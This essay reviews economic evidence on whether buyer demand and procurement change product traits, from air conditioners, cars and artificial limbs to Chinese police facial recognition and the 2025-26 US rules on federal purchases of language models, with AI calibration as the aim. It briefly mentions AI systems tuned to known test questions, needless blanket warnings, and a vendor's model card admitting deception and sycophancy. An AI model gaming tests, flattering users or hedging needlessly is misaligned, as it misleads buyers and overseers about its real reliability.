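Counts of new drugs and vaccines show whether demand brings more products to market. Advocates of steering AI have the narrower aim of changing a property of general AI systems, which developers will sell in any case. The best-studied property of this kind is energy use. People buy air conditioners for cooling and cars for transport. Energy use is one trait among several, and makers can reduce it in exchange for a higher price or lower performance. When energy becomes more expensive, every buyer has a reason to care more about that trait, and economists can study how manufacturers and inventors respond.

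### Air conditioners in the Sears catalogue

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, used catalogues from the American retailer Sears as a record of what manufacturers could make and chose to sell. Their data covered 735 room air conditioners from 1958 to 1993, 275 central air conditioners from 1967 to 1988, and 415 gas water heaters from 1962 to 1993. The catalogues listed each model's features and the price customers paid. Newell and colleagues divided this price by an index of what manufacturers paid for labour, materials and capital to get a rough measure of the real cost of making each model.

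Average energy use can fall for several reasons. Engineers might have become better at making air conditioners in general, or better at saving energy in particular. Manufacturers might also have learned nothing new and simply offered more of the efficient models they already knew how to build. To separate these explanations, Newell and colleagues estimated how the cost of a model depended on its features, and let the relationship change over time:

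ln(cost) = a + b × ln(energy use) + c × ln(capacity)

Here b is negative, because a model that uses less energy costs more to make. When a falls, all models become cheaper to make, and the speed of that fall is the overall rate of progress. When b moves toward zero, saving energy becomes cheaper relative to everything else, so progress has changed direction. If the models on sale change while a and b stay the same, no new technology is involved.

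For room air conditioners in 1975, b was about −0.4, so cutting energy use by 10% added about 4% to the cost, or $12 on a $300 machine. Newell and colleagues allowed manufacturers three years to redesign their products after a change in energy prices. They found that a 10% rise in electricity prices shrank b by about a tenth, so the same energy saving would add a little under $11. The effect was proportionally similar for central air conditioners, but less certain. They found no effect for water heaters.

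Neither energy prices nor government standards had a clear effect on the overall pace of progress for any of the products, but energy prices did change the direction of progress in cooling. Between 1960 and 1980, the average room air conditioner on sale became much cheaper but only slightly more efficient. Over the next decade, its efficiency improved a lot, while its price fell only slightly.

### Prices, standards and labels

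Newell and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level, or if the government had never set efficiency standards. Relative to manufacturers' other costs, electricity became 24% more expensive between 1973 and 1993, and natural gas 69%. The table shows how much the average efficiency of the models on sale rose after 1973, and how much of the rise each cause accounts for in the simulations. The parts don't add up to the total because the effects interact.

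| | Room air conditioners (to 1993) | Central air conditioners (to 1988) | Gas water heaters (to 1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rise in efficiency | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Due to energy prices | 8.2% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Due to standards | 7.1% | not estimated | 7.6% |
| Due to neither | 12.7% | 36.8% | −1.1% |

Prices account for between a quarter and a half of the improvement. The figure for room air conditioners has a standard error of 5.0 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. For both kinds of air conditioner, the largest part of the improvement had no measurable link to prices or standards, though Newell and colleagues note that government-funded research may explain some of it. This matters for judging additionality in AI, because if models became better calibrated after a large buyer started asking for calibration, some of that improvement would probably have happened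 without the buyer's request.

A 1987 law set minimum efficiency standards that room air conditioners and water heaters had to meet by 1990. While manufacturers prepared for the deadline, efficiency rose about 2% a year faster than it otherwise would have, though this estimate would also include the effects of anything else that changed between 1987 and 1990. The standards mainly removed the least efficient models from sale, as the law intended. A government that refused to buy AI systems below some level of calibration might have a similar effect. It would push the worst-calibrated systems out of the government market but give developers already above the threshold no reason to improve.

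The result most relevant to AI is about labels. From 1980, manufacturers of room air conditioners and water heaters had to display each model's energy efficiency and estimated running cost. Newell and colleagues compared how strongly energy prices affected the models on sale before and after labelling, on a scale where 1 is the effect they would expect if buyers took full account of running costs. The effect rose from 0.00 to 1.18 for room air conditioners and from 0.33 to 0.58 for water heaters. If these estimates are right, higher electricity prices did little to change which room air conditioners were on sale until buyers could see which ones used less electricity.

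Data on central air conditioners, which had no labels until 1988, give some support to this reading. Their responsiveness barely changed around 1981, so a general rise in concern about energy doesn't easily explain what happened to the other products. But central air conditioners had a response of about 1.4 without labels, perhaps because people take more care over a bigger purchase. The estimates are also imprecise. The standard error on the pre-label figure for room air conditioners is 0.63, so the data can't rule out a full response before labelling.

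How far demand can improve a trait also depends on how much the improvement costs. Cutting a water heater's energy use by 10% in 1975 added about 40% to its cost, ten times as much as for a room air conditioner. In the years after labelling, a 1% rise in energy prices raised the efficiency of room air conditioners by 0.87% and that of water heaters by only 0.14%. An estimate for AI would need to include how much money or capability a developer gives up for a given gain in calibration. Modest demand could be enough if the developer gives up little, but the same demand might produce only a small improvement if the developer gives up a lot.

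### When buyers want power instead

A property that buyers don't pay much for can improve far less than the technology allows, as fuel economy did in American cars. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) applied a similar method to cars sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006, estimating the trade-off between fuel economy, weight and engine power and how it improved each year. Petrol was cheap for most of this period. Knittel calculated that if manufacturers had kept weight and power at their 1980 levels, fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% by 2006. The average fuel economy of new cars actually rose by less than 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while horsepower rose by 80% and weight by 12%.

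Engineers had therefore made engines far more efficient, but manufacturers used most of the improvement to sell heavier and more powerful cars. Judging by fuel economy alone, someone would have concluded that the technology had hardly advanced. The study doesn't isolate the effect of demand, since manufacturers and regulators also influenced what people could buy. But the pattern fits the Sears data, in which manufacturers used technical progress to lower purchase prices while energy was cheap and to improve efficiency after energy prices rose.

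AI developers may face similar choices. A developer that gets more out of the same computing power could let a system check its answers for longer, or offer the same checking as before at a lower price. Research that makes better calibration possible won't necessarily produce better-calibrated products. The comparison with cars is weaker where the properties don't compete. Adding weight to a car always uses more fuel, but some training methods might improve both an AI system's capability and its calibration.

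### What inventors worked on

Patents are better evidence than product changes of whether fuel prices affect what inventors work on, because a manufacturer can respond to prices with engineering it already has. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that a 1% rise in energy prices eventually raised the share of patents going to energy technologies by about 0.35%. More than half of this response came within five years.

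An earlier draft, Popp (1999), describes the data, which cover 22 groups of technology. Half concern energy supply, such as solar power, and half concern energy use, such as recovering waste heat from factories. Popp used shares of all patent applications rather than raw counts, because inventors' general willingness to patent changes over time. In most groups, applications peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. Using citations by later patents to measure how useful earlier ones had been, Popp found that energy research had become less productive over time. Studies that ignore this decline underestimate the effect of prices, because inventors were running short of good ideas while they responded to higher prices.

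Ley, Stucki and Woerter later found a similar figure in a study of industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, industries produced 3.4% more green patents, and the ratio of green to other patents was 4.8% higher. The ratio is more relevant to steering AI research, since it measures a change in the mix of research. None of these figures is directly comparable with the 0.23 that Dubois and colleagues found for drugs, because that figure measures the response to expected revenue, and a 1% rise in the price of fuel doesn't necessarily raise the revenue from fuel-saving products by 1%.

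The car industry provides a stronger test, because electric and petrol cars compete for the same buyers. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) classed car patents from 80 countries as clean (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) or dirty (internal combustion). A rise in the world oil price affects all companies at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other events in the same year. But fuel taxes differ between countries, and each company depends on some countries more than others. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a fuel price for each company by averaging national prices, including tax, with more weight on the countries where the company had patented before. A 10% rise in this price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones.

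Aghion and colleagues also found evidence of path dependence. Companies that had patented more dirty technology in the past went on to patent more of it, and the same was true of clean technology. This could partly reflect lasting differences between companies, since one that is good at engines will keep improving them, although the researchers adjusted for such differences. Companies whose inventors worked in countries with a lot of past clean patenting also tended to produce more clean patents themselves, and a company's own talents can't so easily explain this pattern.

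Acemoglu later used the car data to estimate the parameters of the two-good model, treating fuel as an input that makes one of the goods more expensive to produce. He found that clean and dirty cars are fairly close substitutes, so when fuel prices rise, drivers switch to clean cars and research shifts toward them as their sales grow. With δσ at about 0.5, path dependence doubles the long-run response.

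The AI equivalent of a fuel price would be a cost that rises with every confident mistake, such as a contract penalty or legal liability for the harm. Buyers can switch between AI systems much as drivers switch between cars, so this cost could shift sales, and then research, toward better-calibrated systems. But whoever chooses the system would have to pay it, as drivers pay for fuel.

Dugoua and Gerarden's *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* followed individual inventors and found that when natural gas prices rose, most of the extra patents on clean electricity came from people who already worked on it. New inventors accounted for a smaller share of the extra patents than they usually do of clean patents. If the same holds in AI, demand for calibration will achieve more when many researchers already specialise in it, and paying to train such researchers could make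 later purchasing rules more effective.

### Artificial limbs for two armies

Fuel prices affect everyone who buys a car or an air conditioner, while procurement works through the requirements and payment terms of a single large buyer. There is much less evidence on whether those requirements and terms change a product's traits. The most detailed evidence is in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation* (Clemens and Rogers, 2023), which studies American patents for artificial limbs during the Civil War and the First World War.

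About 35,000 Union soldiers survived the Civil War with an amputation. The government paid fixed rates for their artificial limbs, $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm. A board of physicians approved the designs, each veteran chose from the approved makers, and in most cases makers couldn't charge the veteran extra. One leading maker told the government that a leg cost $150 to produce, twice the government's rate. Clemens and Rogers estimate from census data that the payments covered roughly three-quarters of the pre-war cost of a leg and two-thirds of the cost of an arm. Makers therefore had to find cheaper production methods to earn a profit.

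In the First World War, some 300,000 soldiers worldwide survived amputations. Only about 4,000 of them were American, but US companies supplied many of the limbs used in Europe. By then, military doctors had largely replaced veterans in choosing the limbs. The doctors mainly wanted to get the men back to work and cared much less about comfort. The US Army required months of rehabilitation with a standard-issue limb before discharge, and doctors recommended toughening the stump by pounding it on a hard surface. Clemens and Rogers don't know exactly how the authorities paid for limbs in this war. The most common type of military contract at the time was cost-plus, in which the buyer covers the maker's costs and adds a fee, so the maker gains little by reducing costs.

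Clemens and Rogers read about 1,200 patents for artificial limbs and other medical and mechanical devices to find out what inventors were trying to improve, and recorded which traits each patent emphasised. A patent that described a knee joint's "great simplicity, and therefore cheapness" counted toward both simplicity and cost. They built keyword lists from these patents and used software to add words that appeared in similar contexts. They then trained a machine-learning model on the patents they had read and applied it to about 750,000 others. They added work attachments, such as fittings for holding a hammer or a welding tool, as a trait later, so they identified those with a keyword search alone.

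The next table shows how the share of limb patents emphasising each trait changed between the pre-war and wartime years, in percentage points. The British figures come from simpler keyword searches.

| Trait | US, Civil War | US, First World War | Britain, First World War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | +15.2 | +7.9 | +2.8 |
| Simplicity | +23.8 | +4.3 | +22.6 |
| Adjustability | +17.1 | +9.9 | +11.8 |
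| Comfort | +15.0 | −11.9 | −23.0 |
| Work attachments | +4.9 | +6.5 | +11.2 |
| Appearance | −18.2 | +3.3 | −20.9 |

The differences mostly match what the buyers wanted. Emphasis on cost and simplicity rose most when the government paid low fixed prices. Emphasis on comfort rose when veterans chose their own limbs and fell when doctors chose. Attachments for work became more common when governments wanted veterans back in employment, although the American increase is only marginally statistically significant.

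Clemens and Rogers acknowledge that the two wars, half a century apart, differ in many ways besides their contracts, but they offer two further reasons to think the fixed prices mattered. The government's payment covered less of the cost of artificial arms than of legs, and patents for arms shifted more toward cost reduction. Interest in cheaper production also rose suddenly during the Civil War. The leading maker's patents went back to 1846, and the emphasis on production had changed only gradually during the 1850s, so the wartime jump doesn't look like the normal development of a young industry.

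The British data fit the argument about comfort and attachments better than the argument about cost. Emphasis on simplicity rose almost as much in Britain during the First World War as it had in the United States during the Civil War, and Clemens and Rogers have no evidence of similarly low fixed payments in the later war. Perhaps any army that suddenly needs thousands of limbs prefers simple ones, however it pays for them. The United States granted only 15 patents for artificial limbs in the five years around 1859, so a few documents could also change the pre-war shares considerably.

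The evidence on appearance is weaker still. Clemens and Rogers (2020), an earlier version of the study, cited it as an example of a trait that followed buyers' preferences. But the Civil War estimate changes from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 8 when they compare limbs with a weighted mix of other technologies, and the later version calls the evidence weak. The findings on comfort, and on cheaper production during the Civil War, hold across their methods.

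The wars also led to more limb patents, which more than tripled in the Civil War and doubled in the First World War relative to patents for other medical and mechanical technologies. Clemens and Rogers estimate that in the Civil War a 1% increase in revenue led to slightly more than a 1% increase in patents, about four times the response that Dubois and colleagues found for drugs. Clemens and Rogers suggest that inventors respond more quickly in a crisis. But the increase didn't last, and the United States went from granting 87 limb patents in the five years around 1865 to 27 in the five years around 1869.

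A patent can emphasise comfort without the limb being comfortable. Many of these inventions were produced, and companies with patents supplied nearly all the legs and almost 90% of the arms that Union veterans had received by May 1866. Yet when the government later offered veterans a replacement limb or cash, the great majority took the cash. After the First World War, many veterans also preferred to manage without an artificial limb. Clemens and Rogers take this as a sign that quality was still low. Demand had changed what inventors tried to do and what they said about it, but it hadn't produced limbs that most veterans wanted to keep using. In AI, more research papers or product announcements about calibration would be similarly weak evidence that systems had become better calibrated.

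Payment terms may matter for AI as well. Deliberation uses computing time, and so does asking the user a question and processing the reply. An AI developer on a flat fee, like a limb maker paid $75 a leg, would keep whatever it saved by having its system deliberate less. A buyer who wanted careful work at a fixed price would need to specify the quality and test for it. Paying for computing time would remove the incentive to skimp, but the developer could then earn more from long reasoning that didn't improve the answers.

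The result also depends on who chooses the product. Military doctors had reasons to value employability over comfort, and the veterans had to live with the result. An agency buying an AI system for its staff might choose one that rarely interrupts them with questions, because interruptions are easy to count, even if a system that checked more often would serve the staff or the public better.

### Meters, invoices and tests

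The properties in these studies were easier for buyers to observe than calibration is. An electricity meter shows fuel use in units that have a price, an invoice shows the cost of an artificial limb, and the wearer can feel whether the limb is comfortable. To judge calibration, a buyer needs hundreds of answers and a way to find out which were right.

Even the energy use of an appliance was hard for buyers to see. A household meter shows only the total for all appliances, and only after the purchase. This may be why labels appear to have made such a difference. If people needed a label to act on something they paid for every month, buyers of AI systems will probably need one even more. A standard test with published results might therefore have to come before subsidies or purchasing rules, and would probably cost much less.

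However, test results for AI would be harder to rely on than an energy label. An air conditioner's efficiency in a laboratory is a reasonable guide to its efficiency in a house, but an AI system can be well calibrated on general-knowledge questions and badly overconfident about drug interactions. A hospital would therefore need results on questions like the ones its own doctors ask. Developers could also tune a system to a known set of questions. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, installing software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Regulators can change the questions and keep them secret, but writing new ones is a continuing expense.

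Another advantage of fuel economy is that it affects owners' fuel bills whatever the label says. If the label overstates it, the owner pays more than expected and may complain or buy another brand next time. If an AI system's errors stay hidden, the test result may be the only information buyers ever get, and developers then have a reason to improve the result whether or not the system improves.

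The other two properties are easier to see in ordinary use. People notice when a system asks them a question, much as veterans noticed when a limb hurt, and they can often judge whether the question was worth asking. They are less likely to notice when it should have asked one and didn't. They can also see written reasoning and roughly estimate how much there was from the computing bill, but to find out whether it improved the answer, a buyer would have to compare the system's results on the same tasks with and without deliberation.

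## Police purchases of facial recognition in China

The most direct evidence that government purchasing can change what AI companies develop comes from China. During the 2010s, Chinese police forces bought facial recognition systems from private companies and gave them access to street camera video as part of the work. Developers need enormous numbers of images to train such systems, and they had no private source of comparable size. In two linked studies, economists tracked how much software the companies produced before and after winning police contracts.

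### Contracts with more data and less

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial recognition software and searched for them in nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 contracts with public security agencies, which include the police, border control and some city surveillance offices. Only 1,095 of the companies had won such a contract. In a typical 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

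The study measured output using the official register in which Chinese companies must record new software and major upgrades. A machine-learning model sorted the entries by intended customer, so that a "visual recognition system for smart retail" counted as commercial software and a traffic monitoring system for a smart city counted as government software. The model's customer labels matched human labels only 72% of the time, so a fair number of products are probably in the wrong category.

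Beraja and colleagues compared companies that won police contracts only with each other, because winners were older and better funded than other companies, which would have biased a comparison between the two groups. They called a contract data-rich if it came from a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) that had bought more high-resolution surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce otherwise. They used a triple-difference design, which compares output before and after a company's first contract, between companies that won at different times, and between data-rich and data-scarce contracts. Any police contract brings money, prestige and official contacts. If these benefits are similar for both kinds of contract, they cancel out, and the remaining difference is the effect of the extra data.

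The table shows how many more products companies had released three years after their first police contract.

| | Commercial software | Government software |
|---|---|---|
| After a data-scarce contract | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Additional increase if the contract was data-rich | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Total after a data-rich contract | 7.7 | 8.5 |

The additional 1.9 commercial products equal 20% of what companies had produced before the contract, and the additional 2.9 government products equal 52%. With a standard error of 0.55, the commercial increase could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.9 products.

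The economist Matilde Bombardini raised two objections to an earlier draft. The first, in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, is to measuring a city's data by cameras per resident. If Harbin has 100,000 cameras for 10.6 million people and Daqing has 50,000 for 2.9 million, Daqing counts as richer in data, although the police in Harbin probably record more faces. In the published version, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with total camera numbers and got similar results. They prefer the density measure because a dense network records the same face many times, which makes better training data. Both measures are proxies, since the researchers couldn't observe how much video each company received.

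The second objection is that police forces with many cameras might choose companies with better growth prospects. Before their contracts, the two groups of companies had similar trends in output, and adjusting for age, funding and past output made little difference to the results. But past output wouldn't reveal whether the police were good at spotting companies that were about to grow, so these checks don't fully answer the objection.

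### Reusing data and algorithms

In Beraja and colleagues' model, a police contract affects a company's commercial innovation in two opposing ways. It takes engineers' time away from commercial products, but it also provides data, and the company can use the same images, or an algorithm trained on them, in any number of products. For example, a company might train an algorithm to follow a person from one street camera to the next, then adapt it to follow shoppers through a store. The net effect in the model could go either way, but the results suggest that the data mattered more. They are evidence of a spillover, meaning that research for one buyer ends up in products for others.

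Companies might also have benefited from learning to manage large datasets, and they did register more software for storing and transmitting data after data-rich contracts. But the estimate for commercial AI products hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues controlled for how much of this software each company had produced before its contract, a rough proxy for how much it stood to gain from such learning. They conclude that reuse had an important effect of its own, though they can't tell whether companies reused the video itself or only the trained algorithms. Bombardini asked whether the government restricted what companies could do with the data, but a ban on reusing video would not have prevented the spillover if companies could keep the algorithms.

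### From protests to purchases

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied why Chinese police were buying facial recognition. They used a database of news reports to locate 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, these purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To check, the researchers looked at unrest they could predict from daily weather, such as thunder and rain, combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China. Weather affects whether people protest on a given day but has no obvious effect on police purchases. With this method, the response was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The police also bought more cameras after unrest.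 A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits were in desk jobs.

Measuring whether the technology reduced unrest is harder, because the police bought most where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore examined how much weather that favors protests increased unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the result isn't explained only by some cities being better run or more technologically advanced. The result is still fairly uncertain, because it is significant only at the 10% level in two of the four versions of the analysis, and police forces that bought more AI may also have changed their methods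 in other ways.

The purchases were also followed by more innovation. Companies whose first police contract came after a quarter of above-median unrest released about 10 more products over the next two years, a 49% increase. About five of the additional products were commercial. These companies were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with contracts from other public bodies in similar circumstances.

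What the extra work displaced matters to anyone who wants to redirect research. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that facial recognition companies without contracts produced less, but they looked only at facial recognition, so they can't say whether engineers and investment left other kinds of AI. An earlier working paper, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), includes a model of directed technical change in which demand for surveillance can increase growth while distorting innovation and drawing resources away from other work. The two empirical studies provide much stronger evidence that one field grew than that work shifted between fields.

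### Data or money

A buyer who wants well-calibrated AI would give developers revenue, but probably not data comparable to police video. The Chinese results are therefore relevant only to the extent that revenue had an effect independent of the data.

The data seems to have increased companies' output even without extra money. When Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the value of each contract, the wealth of the area and the tasks involved, the additional output after data-rich contracts stayed about the same. More companies competed for data-rich contracts, and they submitted lower bids, plausibly because they would get data as well as money.

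The effect of money is less clear. Companies released 7.7 more commercial products after data-rich contracts and 5.8 more after data-scarce ones, so the extra data accounts for only about a quarter of the increase after data-rich contracts. Revenue can't explain all the rest, because data-scarce contracts also brought some police video, official contacts and a better reputation. Companies also released 0.9 more commercial products in the same half-year as the contract, which left little time for either money or data to have an effect. Some companies may have already been expanding when they sought police work.

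Contracts from banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services offer a better comparison, since they bring public money but usually much less data. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and colleagues, uses them as a control group in places with recent unrest. For companies that won these contracts, the estimated change in commercial output over the next two years ranged from a fall of 0.4 products to a rise of 1.9, depending on the method. Three of the six estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

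Companies with police contracts released 5.5 more commercial products than this control group. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced the gap to 2.0, which was not statistically significant. The equivalent estimate based on weather-predicted unrest was 1.6 and was significant. Much of the apparent advantage of police contracts may therefore have come from larger contracts going to larger companies. Beraja and colleagues caution that adjusting for contract value removes one way a contract could help a company. A buyer without data to offer would have to rely on the contract's value, and these figures don't show how strong that effect is.

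Later research on public funding that does not come with data has mixed findings. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares Chinese government investment funds with private ones. The government funds backed AI companies with weaker early records, and those companies then grew faster. However, fast growth is easier from a low starting point, and *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, notes that it is unclear whether the innovation justified the spending.

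Ordinary purchasing may even discourage novelty. Arrieta Vidal and Zavala found in *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth* (2026) that German companies with more exposure to government contracts were slightly less likely to introduce products new to the market (0.20 percentage points less for each standard deviation of exposure) and earned more from existing products. They suggest that contracts reward companies for meeting a specification instead of trying something new. The finding is a correlation and isn't specific to AI. It is still a reason for caution about government purchases of language models, because public bodies mostly buy standard licences, according to *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (Frauscher and Sklar, 2025), a report for the Open Contracting Partnership.

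A buyer could try to supply useful data deliberately. To improve calibration, for example, a hospital could let a developer train and test a system on records of diagnoses that later tests confirmed or ruled out, with protection for patients' privacy. The developer might then be able to use what it learned in products for other customers. The Chinese evidence makes this more plausible, but no one in either study tried to improve a property like calibration.

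### What the software counts leave out

Both studies measure innovation by the number of registered products. The count is a reasonable measure of commercial activity. All 103 releases listed in the share prospectus of Megvii, a leading facial recognition company, appear in the register, and companies that register more software tend to have a higher market value. The main results also hold when the count includes only major releases, or only software that recognises faces in video, which is technically harder.

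But the register doesn't record how the systems behave. A facial recognition system typically gives each possible match a score, and the police decide how high the score must be before they act on the match. If high scores are less reliable than they appear, the police will stop more innocent people. Neither study measures whether these scores became more reliable after the contracts, or whether the systems became better at referring doubtful matches to a person. Beraja and colleagues mention that Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government test of accuracy, but they don't connect a company's accuracy to its contracts.

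The studies show that government purchasing was followed by more AI products, including more surveillance software for government customers. They provide less evidence than the research on artificial limbs about whether a buyer can change a particular trait, because Clemens and Rogers at least recorded which traits inventors were trying to improve.

### Other buyers and later demand

The police wanted to prevent protests, and their purchases seem to have partly achieved this. Bombardini pointed out that the companies' gains came with great harm to personal freedom and privacy. The mechanism does not depend on the buyer having good intentions. Anyone who argues that governments should use their purchasing power to steer AI has to consider that some will use it for ends like preventing protests.

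The effects can also spread to other countries. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China in years when they had political unrest. Mature democracies didn't, and there was no similar pattern in China's exports of other advanced technology. The researchers suggest that the Chinese government's demand gave its companies an advantage abroad. A large government that insisted on good calibration might similarly improve the systems available to buyers elsewhere, if those buyers also wanted good calibration.

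Police demand doesn't seem to have tied the companies to surveillance permanently. SenseTime, one of China's best-known facial recognition companies, reported that its city management and security business had fallen below 10% of revenue in 2023, as revenue from its older AI products dropped by 41%. By 2025, generative AI made up 72% of its revenue, according to KrASIA's *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth*. The boom in generative AI would have attracted the company anyway, and one company's sales are weak evidence of the direction of research across a field. Still, the change fits the stable case in Acemoglu's two-good model, in which the effects of temporary pushes fade.

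## US government purchasing rules for language models

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", which is close to a requirement for calibration. Ideological neutrality means that developers must not build in hidden partisan judgments.

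That phrase covers gaps in the evidence, whereas calibration also covers the chance that the model itself is wrong. Historians disagree about how many people died in the Black Death, for example, and a model that mentions the disagreement complies. But if a model invents a court case, the phrase doesn't require it to express any doubt, because the court records are complete and consistent. The invention would violate the requirement to be truthful, but the user would get no warning.

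The phrase also sets no limit on needless warnings. Suppose an agency asks 100 questions and reliable sources conflict on 20 of them. One model adds a warning to every answer. Another warns on 18 of the 20 disputed questions and on 4 of the other 80. Read literally, the phrase favours the first model because it acknowledges uncertainty in all 20 disputed cases, even though its warnings don't help the user. An agency could avoid this by counting both missing and needless warnings, but the order leaves such details to later guidance and directs the officials writing it to avoid being too prescriptive.

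### What vendors have to document

In December 2025, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for an acceptable use policy, a "card" summarizing the model and its test scores, instructions for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Developers already write most of these documents for other customers.

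An agency can ask for more information if it thinks a particular use requires it, such as what the developer did in training to make answers more factual, and what standing instructions tell the model to do when reliable information is incomplete. It can also ask how the model's honesty and accuracy scores differ between ambiguous and straightforward questions, which comes close to measuring calibration and clarification-seeking. But these requests are optional, and the vendor runs the tests. Vought set no pass mark and didn't require agencies to test models themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, notes that the guidance doesn't ban any model and only requires vendors to supply information.

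Agencies have since turned the guidance into contract terms, which differ in how they treat uncertainty. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers with the same title as the guidance, introduced a clause that requires contractors to test for bias, check every year that the system still complies, and correct repeated inaccuracies at their own expense. The department can withhold payment if they don't. However, the clause replaces the phrase about acknowledging uncertainty with "documented limitations". A manual that lists tax law as a weakness is much less useful than a system that flags the particular tax answer it is unsure about. The clause also doesn't apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

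The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies to use, kept the order's wording on the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty. Its clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model for accuracy and objectivity. They have seven days to tell the government about any change that makes outputs materially less truthful. GSA may choose to run its own automated tests of truthfulness, bias and safety. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which an LLM is a material feature. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of standing contracts in November.

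The Pentagon followed on 20 October with templates for its own contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon buyers must comply with the order but can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The budget office's guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had separately ordered the Pentagon to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for purchases. *Tech leader* (R Street Institute) quotes a critic who called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem.

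As of December 2026, the order, the guidance and all three sets of contract terms are in force. The guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### Whether developers have responded

Outsiders can't easily tell whether these rules have changed any model, because vendors send their documents and test results to agencies that don't have to publish them. There is more public evidence of how companies changed the rules. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected to parts of GSA's draft. In the final version, GSA removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, and it asked for reasonable efforts where the order requires results.

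The limited evidence about documentation isn't encouraging. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) examines the model cards for Grok, xAI's LLM. xAI released Grok 4 without a card and later published one in which it acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce them. The card for the next version, Grok 4.1, didn't contain the word "bias". Hickok was writing in March 2026, two weeks after the agencies' deadline, so xAI and other developers may have improved their documents since.

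Better evidence would come from testing models on questions where reliable sources conflict, before and after the rules took effect, and comparing developers that sell to the government with those that don't.

### Supporters and critics

The order's supporters argue that the government shouldn't pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers can buy, so it covers only the government's own purchases. This is a reasonable argument for using procurement instead of regulation, and it would apply equally to a rule about calibration alone. Letting vendors choose their own methods is also sensible when nobody knows which works best.

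The main objection is that the terms are vague enough for officials to use politically. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations urged GSA to remove the principles from its draft because the draft didn't explain how a developer should implement or measure "historical accuracy" or "objectivity". An administration that writes its own tests for undefined terms can fail any model whose answers it dislikes, and developers might adjust their models to avoid failing. Trump did little to ease this concern at the signing, where he urged American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

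This objection is much stronger for neutrality than for uncertainty. People with different politics will disagree about whether an answer on immigration is neutral, but they can agree on how well calibrated a model is. Hickok goes further and doubts that an LLM can judge whether its answers are true, but a buyer can measure calibration without settling that question. The order made the uncertainty requirement harder to defend by putting it in the same rule as the neutrality requirement. When GSA cut the contested language, it kept the words about uncertainty.

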